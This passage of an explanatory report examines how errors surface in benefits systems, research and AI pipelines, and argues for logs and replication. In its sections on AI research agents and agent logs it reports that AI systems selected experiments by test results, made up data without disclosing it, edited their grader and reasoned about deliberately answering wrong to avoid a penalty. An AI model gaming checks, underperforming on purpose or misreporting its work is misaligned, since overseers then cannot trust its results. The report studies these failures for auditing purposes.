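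The date this error surfaced is debatable. The agency stopped the unsupervised findings in August 2015, 22 months after the start, which suggests that someone had accepted that they were unsafe. The Associated Press (2017) reports that a class action had reached the state court that year. But the state did not publish the results of a review until December 2016. If this was the first clear acknowledgement that the past accusations were wrong, the error took 38 months to surface. The August date is better for measuring how long new accusations continued, but the December date is closer to what mattered to someone who had already paid a fine.

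That review produced the best-known figure about MiDAS, an error rate of 93 percent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state had reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 93 percent applies only to the reviewed cases, which were not necessarily typical.

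The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported on about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. The agency had reversed 47.5 percent of the cases it had reviewed that year and confirmed the rest. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) says that the final review covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people, and that 85 percent of the accusations were reversed.

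These figures are hard to reconcile. Reversing 85 percent of 62,784 cases means about 53,400 reversals. If 20,965 of them came from the first review, the agency must have reversed about 80 percent of the remaining 40,357 cases, far above the rate it gave in May. The 85 percent probably applies to only some of the cases, perhaps those that MiDAS decided without staff involvement.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was refunding more than $20.8 million in August 2017, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). At a later court hearing, the state's lawyer disclosed more about how the agency had used MiDAS, its fraud system, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. Jennifer Lord, who had filed the class action, then worried that people "going back a decade" had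 no remedy. If MiDAS also made accusations over older claims, some of the people it harmed may fall outside the dates that the reviews and the lawsuit cover.

### Errors in work done by people

Errors can also take a long time to surface when staff make every decision. The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays monthly compensation for disabilities connected with military service. Its claims processors can propose to reduce a payment if the condition has improved, the veteran misses a required examination, or the original decision contained a clear mistake. Before reducing it, they must send the veteran a letter with the reasons and the proposed date, and allow 60 days for a response.

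The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) examined a random sample of 229 cases from about 27,100 closed in 2024. It estimates that 9,300 of the 27,100, or 34 percent, contained at least one error. Some cases had several.

| Error | Estimated cases |
|---|---|
| Letter did not give proper notice | 4,000 |
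| Staff did not update the sheet that summarizes the veteran's benefits | 2,900 |
| Wrong effective date | 2,900 |
| Staff proposed a reduction but never made a final decision | 1,000 |

About 4,000 cases, or 15 percent, led to improper payments, so the 34 percent is not the share of veterans who received the wrong amount. The improper payments, some too high and some too low, totaled at least $16.9 million. Weak procedures contributed to the errors. The inspectors found that the department had no standard letter for one type of case, checked some final decisions less strictly than the proposals, and had no way to list proposals that still lacked a decision. One recommended remedy is an automated report that finds the unfinished cases.

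Inspectors showed officials the results in August and September 2025, and the officials agreed that the errors had occurred. Counting from January 2024, the errors therefore probably took at least 19 months to surface, but the sample cannot show when they began. The inspectors also found cases from 2025 that staff had closed too early. The VA Office of Inspector General's summary page still lists all four recommendations as open, including the one to correct the errors.

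A well-known research error lasted about twice as long. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that the economies of rich countries with public debt above 90 percent of annual output had shrunk by an average of 0.1 percent a year. Politicians cited the paper to argue for cuts in public spending. One formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet averaged 15 rows instead of 20, leaving out five countries.

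Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce the result. He found the formula after Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet. In April 2013 Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a recalculated average of 2.2 percent growth in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* The missing rows explained only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. The rest came mainly from which years Reinhart and Rogoff had included and how they had weighted the countries. They quickly accepted the spreadsheet error but defended their other choices.

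The formula error surfaced 39 months after the first version of the paper appeared in January 2010, and the authors then issued a corrected version within about a month. This case counts as human work only loosely, because a person chose the wrong rows but the spreadsheet would have repeated the wrong average every time anyone recalculated it. The error surfaced in 2013 because someone outside the project could then look at the formulas.

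### Retracted papers

Journals date both publication and retraction, which makes retracted papers easier to study than most errors. D'souza (2026), in *The Long Tail of AI Errors*, cites a median of 550 days between publication and retraction for 764 AI-related papers. Her article does not name the study behind this figure, and it appears on the website of Enago, which sells services to researchers, including a citation-checking tool. It is also unclear what "AI-related" means, because she describes the papers at one point as flagged for AI-related issues but also discusses retractions in the field of AI and machine learning, where a paper may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the use of AI.

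*Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (R. Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang, 2013) examined 2,047 retracted articles, mostly in biomedicine, and found that retraction took about 33 months on average. The 550-day median for papers involving generative AI is shorter, at about 18 months, but this does not mean that journals find AI errors faster. A few very slow retractions raise an average much more than a median, and these papers are so recent that their slowest retractions have not happened yet.

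The older study has the same problem. The average time to retraction was about 50 months for articles published in 2002 or earlier and about 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become quicker, but the researchers collected their data in 2012, so an article from 2010 could be included only if its journal had retracted it within about two years.

A retraction lag also includes the time a journal spends investigating after someone has accepted that there is a problem, so it tends to overstate how long the error took to surface. D'souza points out that the long delays predate generative AI and that the 550 days are not evidence that AI caused them.

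### The cases side by side

The table also includes the automated survivors' benefits and the Child Benefit suspensions described earlier. If a date is uncertain, the table gives the earliest or latest date the evidence supports.

| Case | Introduced (t₁) | First wrong output (t₂) | First signal (t₃) | Acknowledged (t₄) | Corrected (t₅) | Surfacing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, automated accounts | 1999 | 1999 or soon after | May 2009 at the latest | December 2019 | Unfinished in September 2026 | About 20 years |
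| MiDAS, automated fraud findings | October 2013 | October 2013 | Before August 2014 | August 2015 or December 2016 | Refunds under way in August 2017 | 22 or 38 months |
| Survivors' benefits, automated decisions | By April 2020 | May 2020 | April 2020 | March 2025 | Similar error in November 2025 | Almost 5 years |
| Child Benefit, data match with staff decisions | May 2025 | August 2025 | October 2025 | End of October 2025 | 5,327 payments restored by mid-November 2025 | Under 3 months |
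| Veterans' benefit reductions, staff decisions | Unknown | January 2024 or earlier | Unknown | August 2025 | Recommendations still open | At least 19 months |
| Reinhart and Rogoff, spreadsheet by researchers | By January 2010 | January 2010 | Early 2013 | April 2013 | May 2013 | 39 months |

The times for the two human cases fall well within the range of the automated ones. An average for each group would mean little, because there are only six cases and all of them are in the table because someone eventually noticed the error. The differences among the automated cases are more informative. The Child Benefit error stopped people's payments, and most of them could easily see the mistake because they had not emigrated. The survivors' decisions listed too little evidence, but families whose claims the department had granted had little reason to dispute that.

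### Whether automation hides errors or exposes them

Automation may hide errors because nobody handles the case. A clerk who has refused several families because of a tax refund may start to wonder about the rule, while software applies it to the two-hundredth family exactly as it did to the first. But automation may also expose errors because identical failures pile up, and 200 people with the same grievance are easier to notice than 200 with different ones.

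The example agency can be used to test both. Suppose that its managers investigate once they have received ten complaints about the same thing. If w is the number of wrong decisions a month and c the share of affected people who complain, then

months until investigation = 10 ÷ (w × c)

With 200 wrong refusals a month and 1 percent of victims complaining, the agency gets two complaints a month and reaches ten after five months. (In the earlier timeline, there was only one complaint on file.) Complaints arrive irregularly, so the wait would often be a month or two shorter or longer. Suppose instead that the faulty rule overpays 200 people a month. They may not notice, or may not want to draw attention to it, so only 0.05 percent complain. The agency then gets one complaint every ten months and takes 100 months to reach ten.

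| Error at the example agency | Wrong decisions a month | Share who complain | Months to ten complaints | Wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule refuses people | 200 | 1% | 5 | 1,000 |
| Rule overpays people | 200 | 0.05% | 100 | 20,000 |
| One of 20 kinds of mistake by clerks | 10 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |

The last row supports the argument that automation exposes errors. Suppose clerks also wrongly refuse 200 people each month, but through 20 different misunderstandings of the manual, each affecting ten people. The total number of complaints is the same as for the faulty rule, but it takes 20 times as long for ten people to complain about any one misunderstanding. The calculation leaves out the possibility that clerks notice some of their own mistakes, which is the main point of the opposite argument.

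MiDAS does not fit the calculation. The first review alone found 20,965 false accusations over 22 months, or about 950 a month. If only 1 percent of these people had complained, there would have been ten complaints in about the first five weeks. People filed thousands of appeals, yet the agency carried on for almost two years. The failures accumulated in separate case files, and it took far more than ten complaints for the agency to act. Identical failures help an office detect an error sooner only if it groups complaints by cause and has somebody whose job is to act on the count.

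The delay also depends on whom the error hurts and whether they can see it. A wrongly refused claimant feels the loss at once but may not know the reason. In 2016, Michigan's auditors found that the agency needed to explain its fraud accusations better, FOX 17 reported. Someone who does not know that the system lacked a document cannot point that out. Subpostmasters could see their shortfalls but could not tell whether the cause was a software fault, a mistake at the counter or a dishonest employee. Staff never decided on proposed payment reductions for an estimated 1,000 veterans, who had even less reason to object because they kept receiving their full payments.

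Errors tend to surface sooner when there is something to compare the output with. Child Benefit claimants could show pay records from a British employer, and Herndon could compare his own calculation with the published average. A branch had no second set of accounts that the Post Office would accept against Horizon, and for most of the 20 years, courts did not see the error logs that might have served as one.

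When victims don't complain, the delay depends mostly on how often auditors visit. If they visit the example agency once a year and always detect a faulty rule, no error can last more than 12 months, and one that begins at a random time lasts six months on average. Annual audits would greatly shorten the overpayments, which would otherwise continue for more than eight years, but would make only a modest difference to the wrongful refusals, which complaints would probably reveal within five months anyway.

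## Keeping records from which an error can be found and dated

A complaint or an audit can show that a decision was wrong, but not always why it was wrong or when the error began. Months later, people can rarely reconstruct what data went into the pipeline or which version of each program was running, so they usually have to rely on the log.

### What to record

| What to save for each output | What an investigator can learn from it |
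|---|---|
| Input data and their source | Whether the data were already wrong when they arrived |
| Version of the code and the rules | Which change introduced the fault, and when |
| AI model version, settings and full prompt | Whether a new model or a reworded instruction changed the answers |
| Random seed | Whether the result depended on chance |
| Intermediate outputs | Which step went wrong |
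| Human overrides, with reasons | Whether a person or the software made the decision |
| Discarded runs | Whether someone picked the reported result from several |

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as which cases to use for training. Running the program again with the same seed normally repeats the same choices. An AI model that runs on another company's computers may answer differently even with the same prompt and settings, and the company may withdraw the version that was used. The log should therefore include the model's answer as well as the instructions that produced it.

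Version control software keeps every saved version of a program, prompt or set of rules, together with an identifier, the date, the author and a description of the change. Staff can bring back any earlier version or list the lines that differ between two of them, so the log needs to record only the identifier of the version used.

A complete history also shortens the search for a fault. Suppose the example agency has changed its rules 64 times since a version it knows was correct. Staff run a wrongly decided claim through version 32. If the result is right, the fault came later, and if it is wrong, the fault came in version 32 or earlier. Each test halves the number of versions left to check, so six tests are enough, since 64 = 2⁶. This works only if the old versions still run and the fault remained in every version after it first appeared.

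### Tracing a wrong refusal

On 1 June, a claimant complains to the example agency that it counted a tax refund as income. The agency has this record of the decision:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No. 40317, decided 14 May |
| Input | Claim form and bank statement, with links to the scans of 2 May |
| Reading program | Version 3.2, with AI model version, prompt 11 and seed 7 |
| Facts copied | Wages of $900 a month; one payment of $600, described as a tax refund |
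| Rules | Version 18, loaded 1 February, in effect from 1 March |
| Income calculated | $1,500 a month |
| Income limit | $1,200 a month |
| Result | Refused: income above the limit |
| Letter program | Version 5, letter sent 15 May |
| Human override | None |
| Discarded runs | One, on 2 May, because the first scan was blurred |

A clerk first compares the scans with the copied facts. They match, so the reading program made no mistake. The calculated income of $1,500 is the sum of $900 and $600, so the rules treated the refund as monthly income. The clerk then runs the same facts through version 17 of the rules. The calculated income is now $900 and the claim succeeds. Version 18 therefore introduced the fault, and the version history shows when it was loaded (t₁, 1 February), who loaded it and which line changed.

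To find the first wrong output, the clerk runs all claims decided since 1 March through both versions and looks for the earliest claim with a different result. Searching for claims with one-off payments would be less exact, because the rule does not change the outcome of every such claim.

If the agency had saved only the result, "income above the limit", the clerk could not have known whether the rule was faulty or the bank statement had been misread. Even the full record would not have prompted anyone to look for an error, because the software followed version 18 as written.

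### A calculator whose old rules were gone

The US Department of Veterans Affairs could not trace the faults in its disability calculator this way. The department pays special monthly compensation for severe disabilities, such as blindness or the loss of two limbs. The rules are complicated, and staff must use a calculator to find the right payment level. The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) explains in *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025) that staff could choose between two calculators. The older one, from 2011, was on a separate internal website, so staff had to copy its results by hand. The newer one, whose first documented release was in 2017, was part of the claims system and filled in the results automatically.

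In 2023 the department converted the newer calculator's rules to a new version. That November, VA OIG received an allegation that the calculator gave wrong results for several combinations of disabilities. Inspectors entered those combinations, and others they had chosen, into both calculators. The older calculator was right every time, while the newer one gave wrong results or an error message.

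Most of the wrong results would have led to underpayments, ranging from $132.74 to $4,170.59 a month. For example, a veteran with very poor sight in one eye and only light perception in the other qualifies for the compensation, but the newer calculator showed no entitlement, which would have cost the veteran $1,153.65 a month. One wrong result would have led to an overpayment of $373.18.

The department agreed that all these results were wrong but could not say what had caused the errors or when they began. One of its program managers explained that the old rules were no longer available for comparison. The conversion may have introduced the faults or carried over ones that had been there since 2017.

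The difference affects repayment. If staff had relied on the calculator in November 2023, the veteran in the example would have lost about $12,700 by October 2024, when the department disabled it. If they had relied on it in January 2018 and the fault already existed, the loss would have been about $93,000 at the same monthly rate. If October 2024 is taken as the acknowledgement, the surfacing time could be anywhere from 11 months to about seven years.

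It is also unclear whether any veteran lost money, because the inspectors did not test real claims. Staff might have noticed a wrong result, and a second reviewer had to sign most decisions at these payment levels. Staff had to put a copy of the calculator's result in each claims folder, but the inspectors could find out which calculator staff had used only by opening the folders one by one. A searchable field with the calculator's name and version would have let them list the cases to check.

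In May 2026, VA OIG's page on the review still listed as open the recommendation to correct the errors and certify the results. The OIG had closed the other recommendation, to plan further testing, in October 2025.

### Overrides that nobody reviewed

The same claims system does keep a record when staff override it by ignoring a warning or changing a calculated result, and it requires a justification each time. Staff need to be able to override it because software can be wrong or out of date. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that staff made 50,800 overrides from April to September 2024.

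The inspectors sampled overrides of five types of warning. For three types, all 46 sampled overrides were warranted. The other two types warned about unnecessary medical reexaminations and about rating the same symptoms twice. Of the 26,600 overrides of these two types, an estimated 5,200 were unwarranted, and about 4,700 more were warranted but the recorded reason did not explain them. Together, these roughly 9,900 overrides made up 37 percent of the total for the two types. One unwarranted override kept a veteran on a temporary 100 percent disability rating after it should have fallen to 10 percent, which led to an overpayment of about $16,000.

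Some of these records go back to 2017, but hardly anyone was reading them. In 2018 the department assigned its quality teams to review overrides. It withdrew the procedures in 2019 and the duty in 2020, after finding that the data were hard to sort and that most overrides were correct. One office had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review. Managers can produce a summary for only 90 days at a time, so covering seven years would take 29 reports. The summaries also include overrides that staff reversed before they finished the decision. The department is testing a replacement, which it aims to complete by the end of 2026.

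The department also had not published any guidance on what a justification should contain, which may help explain why two reviews reached conflicting results. VA OIG found that all 24 overrides of a calculated disability rating in its sample were warranted. The department's own review of the same type of override found only about 64 percent accurate. If that were the true rate, the chance of drawing 24 correct overrides in a row would be 0.64²⁴, or about 1 in 45,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards or looked at different kinds of cases.

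### What a finished paper leaves out

Readers of a research paper usually see only the experiments its authors chose to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines what this hides when AI does the research. The study tested two open-source systems that write machine learning papers, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2 (a version of the system described earlier).

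The researchers invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Each item is a row of shapes in up to four colours, which a hidden rule labels as accepted or rejected. A rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new rows. The researchers looked for four faults: choosing easy data sets, using test data in training, reporting only the more flattering measure of success, and selecting experiments by their test results.

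To test for the first fault, the researchers offered each system 20 data sets of increasing difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice, and did not favour easy data sets. The AI Scientist favoured easy ones when it could see the best score anyone had achieved on each data set. The easiest fifth then made up 47 percent of its choices, compared with 18 percent without the scores.

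The researchers reversed 20 or 30 percent of the test labels to detect whether a system had used the test data. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only 80 or 70 percent of the labels, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Six of the 40 runs scored above the limit, and three of these reached 100 percent. The researchers found no sign that the systems had looked at the test data, but in the flagged runs the systems had used only part of the data or made up their own. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers concerned disclosed this, nor did some of the AI Scientist's papers, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect it. The test can also miss a system that looks at the test data but still scores below the limit.

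The third fault did not clearly appear either. The researchers gave the systems two equally valid measures and arranged the test data so that one came out lower. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions named first. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist used neither measure and substituted others, such as one it invented.

The fourth fault did appear. Machine learning researchers normally choose between methods by their scores on training and validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst on all three kinds of data. They then left the training and validation scores unchanged but swapped the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score and the worst had the best. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices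 before and after the swap.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

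After the swap, the AI Scientist chose the worst experiment almost half the time. Selecting this way exaggerates results even when every score is genuine. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and each test score is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of the five scores will average about 72.3 percent. A paper that reports only this score makes the method look better than it is, and a reader can find the other four scores only in a log that includes discarded runs.

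### What an auditor finds with the logs

Luo and colleagues then gave Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 projects for each fault, half of which had the fault. When the model saw only the paper, it classified 51.4 percent of the projects correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. When it also saw the logs and code, it classified 74.0 percent correctly.

| Fault | Detected from paper alone | Detected with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
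|---|---|---|---|
| Easy data sets | 67% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering measure | 42% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test results | 32% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 30% |

Even with the logs and code, the auditor missed about 22% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. It missed a third of the cases of selection by test results, the fault for which the researchers had found the strongest evidence in both systems.

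Real faults may be harder to find. Some of the four were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For the use of test data, they changed the code and edited the logs to match, which guaranteed that the fault left a trace. A real system may do something its log does not record. The comparison also adds logs and code together, so it does not show how much the logs help on their own. Still, the result supports the researchers' recommendation that journals require both for AI-generated papers. Journals would also need some assurance that nobody had altered the logs, since the researchers' own edits show that this is possible.

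### Reading the logs of AI agents

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI agents. Most benchmarks report only how many tasks an agent passed. A useful log also records the instructions and tools the agent received, each action it took and its result, and the agent's answer and how the benchmark graded it.

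The researchers read hundreds of logs and collected cases from other groups. Some agents scored too high because they had found the answers in online blogs, copied a repair from a later version of the code, or changed the program that graded them. Other scores were too low. A grading bug in one benchmark led to a 16 percent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Logs also show harm that a pass rate does not, such as customer service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount.

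Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent has to help simulated airline customers while following a company policy. The score is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all five attempts. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task would score only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent.

The researchers searched the logs of 13 models for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often. AI models then judged whether the benchmark should have accepted the answers, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks:

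- nine in which the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy;
- eight with ambiguous instructions;
- eight with errors in the database or the grading.

Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The two averages imply a score of about 1.6 percent on the 25 faulty tasks, so nearly all the improvement comes from removing tasks that agents almost always failed. Because the researchers began with tasks that agents failed, they may have missed faulty ones that agents passed too easily, and the corrected score could be somewhat too high. But another team had independently found many of the same problems, so the researchers probably did not simply discard hard tasks.

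The logs also showed a difference between two models that an airline would have missed if it had compared only their overall scores, which were about the same. In the 13 valid tasks where the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Many logs include the reasoning an AI model writes before it acts. Kirgis and colleagues consider this especially valuable because signs of intent often appear there first. In one case they cite, OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. But the written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer or include a reason that had no influence. In the logs from Luo and colleagues' study, Agent Laboratory's stated reason for making up a data set was faster training. The code is good evidence that the system made up the data,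 but the stated reason may not be the real one. Swapping the test scores avoids this problem because it shows how the system's choice changes, regardless of the reason it gives.

### Volume, privacy and gaps

An agent may take thousands of steps and produce millions of words on one task, so having an AI model read every log can be expensive. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this still costs less than running more tests, because the model needs to go through a log only a few times. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises setting a purpose before starting, such as checking whether a test with 40 cybersecurity challenges worked as intended.

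The example agency can keep every record but should expect to read only a fraction of them. If each record with its scans takes up 5 megabytes, a month's 10,000 claims need 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A clerk who spent five minutes on each record would need more than 800 hours to read them all.

Privacy is a better reason to keep less. The agency's log contains bank statements, and a veteran's file contains medical records. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. The agency could also delete the scans after a year and keep the copied facts and version numbers for longer. It could still trace the tax refund error, because the copied facts were right and the rule was wrong. But it could no longer discover that the reading program had misread a 1 as a 7, since only the scan would show the original figure.

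### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the systems' operation. Article 19 requires providers, who develop the systems or put them on the market, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 gives organizations that use the systems the same duty and requires them to monitor the systems' operation. Other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period.

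Six months is short compared with the time most errors take to surface. The example agency acknowledged its error on 1 November. If it had deleted each log after six months, it would have had no logs from before 1 May and would have lost the records of 400 of the 1,600 wrong refusals, including the first. Of the six real cases compared earlier, only the Child Benefit error surfaced within six months.

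The Act also leaves open most of what the records must contain. It sets a minimum only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* suggests giving each data set and each run an identifier. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight between people and AI. The veterans' overrides support this argument, because in thousands of cases the system recorded what staff had done but not a valid reason for it.

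Some pipelines may fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. The example agency's income rule, which people wrote line by line, might not qualify, even though it caused every wrong refusal.

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

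Systems on the market before the new dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, by August 2030 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A benefits office that buys an existing system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the Act requires any logs, unless its design changes significantly or another law requires logs sooner.

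## Repeating the work: re-runs, independent rebuilds and replication

With good records, somebody can repeat the work and compare the results. If the results differ, one of them is wrong, even if nobody has complained. If they agree, what that proves depends on how much of the original work the second attempt reused.

A re-run reuses the code and the data, an independent rebuild reuses the data and the written description, and a replication tests the claim on new data. These terms vary between fields, but WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* makes a similar distinction, using "reproducibility" for the same analysis of the same data and "replicability" for the same question with new data.

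### What each form can reveal

Suppose the example agency's manual says that only regular payments count as income, but a programmer forgot to exclude one-off payments such as tax refunds. Re-running the program only repeats the month's 200 wrong refusals. If a second programmer writes the income rule again from the manual, the two versions give different results for those 200 claims, and a clerk can check them to see which version is right.

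Now suppose the manual itself tells staff to count every payment. The second programmer follows it, and the two versions agree on all 10,000 claims. To find this mistake, somebody has to compare the manual with the law.

| Error | Re-run | Independent rebuild | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number copied wrongly into the paper | Yes | Yes | Only if the mistake is large |
| Result depends on a random seed or software version | Yes, if these change | Often | Sometimes |
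| Mistake in the code | No | Usually | Sometimes |
| Wrong specification | No | No | Only if the new study uses a different one |
| Wrong input data | No | No | Yes, if the new data come from another source |
| Data leakage | No | Only if the new code happens to avoid it | Yes, if the new cases are really new |
| Chance result | No | No | Usually |

The table covers only the errors that people can find by comparing results. Someone who re-runs code may also spot a mistake by reading it. Replication can reveal the most kinds of error, but it gives the least information about the cause. A different result on new data may come from a coding mistake, chance, or a real difference between the people in the two studies.

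A rebuild also has to be independent to be of much use. Two programmers may make the same mistake if they use the same software library, and an AI model doing the rebuild may have been trained on the original code. The veterans' inspectors were lucky to have an older disability calculator to test the faulty one against.

### How to repeat a result

It helps to choose the number to check before starting, because a paper may report hundreds. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on machine learning papers, picking the experiment that needed the fewest resources but still supported each paper's central claim. For one image recognition paper, the target was 79.42 percent accuracy on a particular set of test images.

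The next step is to decide how close the new number must be to the original to count as a match. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures: the percentage difference between the two numbers, and the difference divided by the original standard error, which describes how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. A common limit for the second measure is 1.96 standard errors.

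The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose a paper reports an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, and a rebuild gives 0.62. The difference is 24 percent but only 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6 standard errors. If the standard error is 0.01 and the rebuild gives 0.53, the difference is 6 percent but 3 standard errors. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could call either rebuild a success. The limit of 1.96 is also loose for a rebuild, because it allows for differences between samples and a rebuild uses the same sample.

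Whoever repeats the work should not see the published number until the end. Kohler and colleagues blanked out every value in the results tables before their AI agents began. In earlier versions of their system, agents that could see the results often copied them.

Finally, somebody has to trace each discrepancy to its cause. The simplest way is to compare intermediate results in order, such as the number of rows left after each filter, until the first difference appears. The error may be in the repetition, not the original work. One paper in Kohler and colleagues' study did not explain how its data recorded party membership, so an agent assumed that the code 100 meant Democrats, when the right code was 200. The omission gives no reason to doubt the paper's result.

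### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches a model during training. The test data should measure the model's accuracy on unseen cases, so leakage makes its score too high.

Suppose a researcher trains a model to predict which benefit claims contain a mistake, and tests it on 100 claims. Some people sent in the same form twice, so 30 of the 100 test claims are also in the training data. The model has memorized these and gets all 30 right. It gets 60 percent of the other 70 right, which is 42. The reported accuracy is

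(30 + 42) ÷ 100 = 72 percent

The model would be right about only 60 percent of new claims. If 60 percent of all claims contain no mistake, a program that always answered "no mistake" would do just as well. A re-run gives 72 percent again, and a rebuild gives roughly the same result if the paper says only that the researcher divided the data at random. Looking for duplicates or testing the model on new claims would reveal the error.

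Leakage can take other forms. A model that predicts appeals may use a field that staff fill in only after an appeal arrives. Researchers may also train a model on recent cases and test it on older ones, although in practice it would have to predict future cases.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, became interested in leakage through research on civil war. Several papers claimed that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. According to *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), an early version of their study, they narrowed 124 recent papers to 15 that predicted civil war and used separate test data. Complete code and data were available for 12 of these. Kapoor and Narayanan read the code, corrected the errors they found and reran the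 analyses.

Four of the 12 papers had leakage. Three used data in which missing values had been filled in for the training and test sets together, and the fourth used variables that stood in for the outcome. After the corrections, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, and re-running the code would have reproduced the inflated results.

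Kapoor and Narayanan also collected cases from other fields. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. As of May 2024, the latest count on their website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, was 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 publications that reported the errors.

A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648. Twenty of the 41 publications give the number of papers they examined, and together they report leakage in 560 of 1,014, or 55 percent. That rate probably overstates how common leakage is in machine learning research in general, since people are more likely to review a field, and to publish the review, if they suspect a problem. The total of 648 is almost certainly too low. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan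 call it a vast underestimate, because most fields have had no systematic search.

Leakage can go unnoticed for years, even in a prominent paper. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* that had been cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered the leakage, about three years later.

### Getting the number and finding the error

A re-run can reproduce a result even when the code is wrong. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* covers 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85 percent of the results were fully reproducible, yet about 25 percent of the studies had coding errors, not counting trivial ones such as a broken file path. If both percentages apply to the same papers, at least 10 percent must have had reproducible results despite faulty code.

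Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, measured the two skills separately in a randomized trial. At seven events in 2024, they assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science study with its code and data. The organizers knew of coding errors in these studies but had not made them public. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few selected numbers, look for errors and propose further checks.

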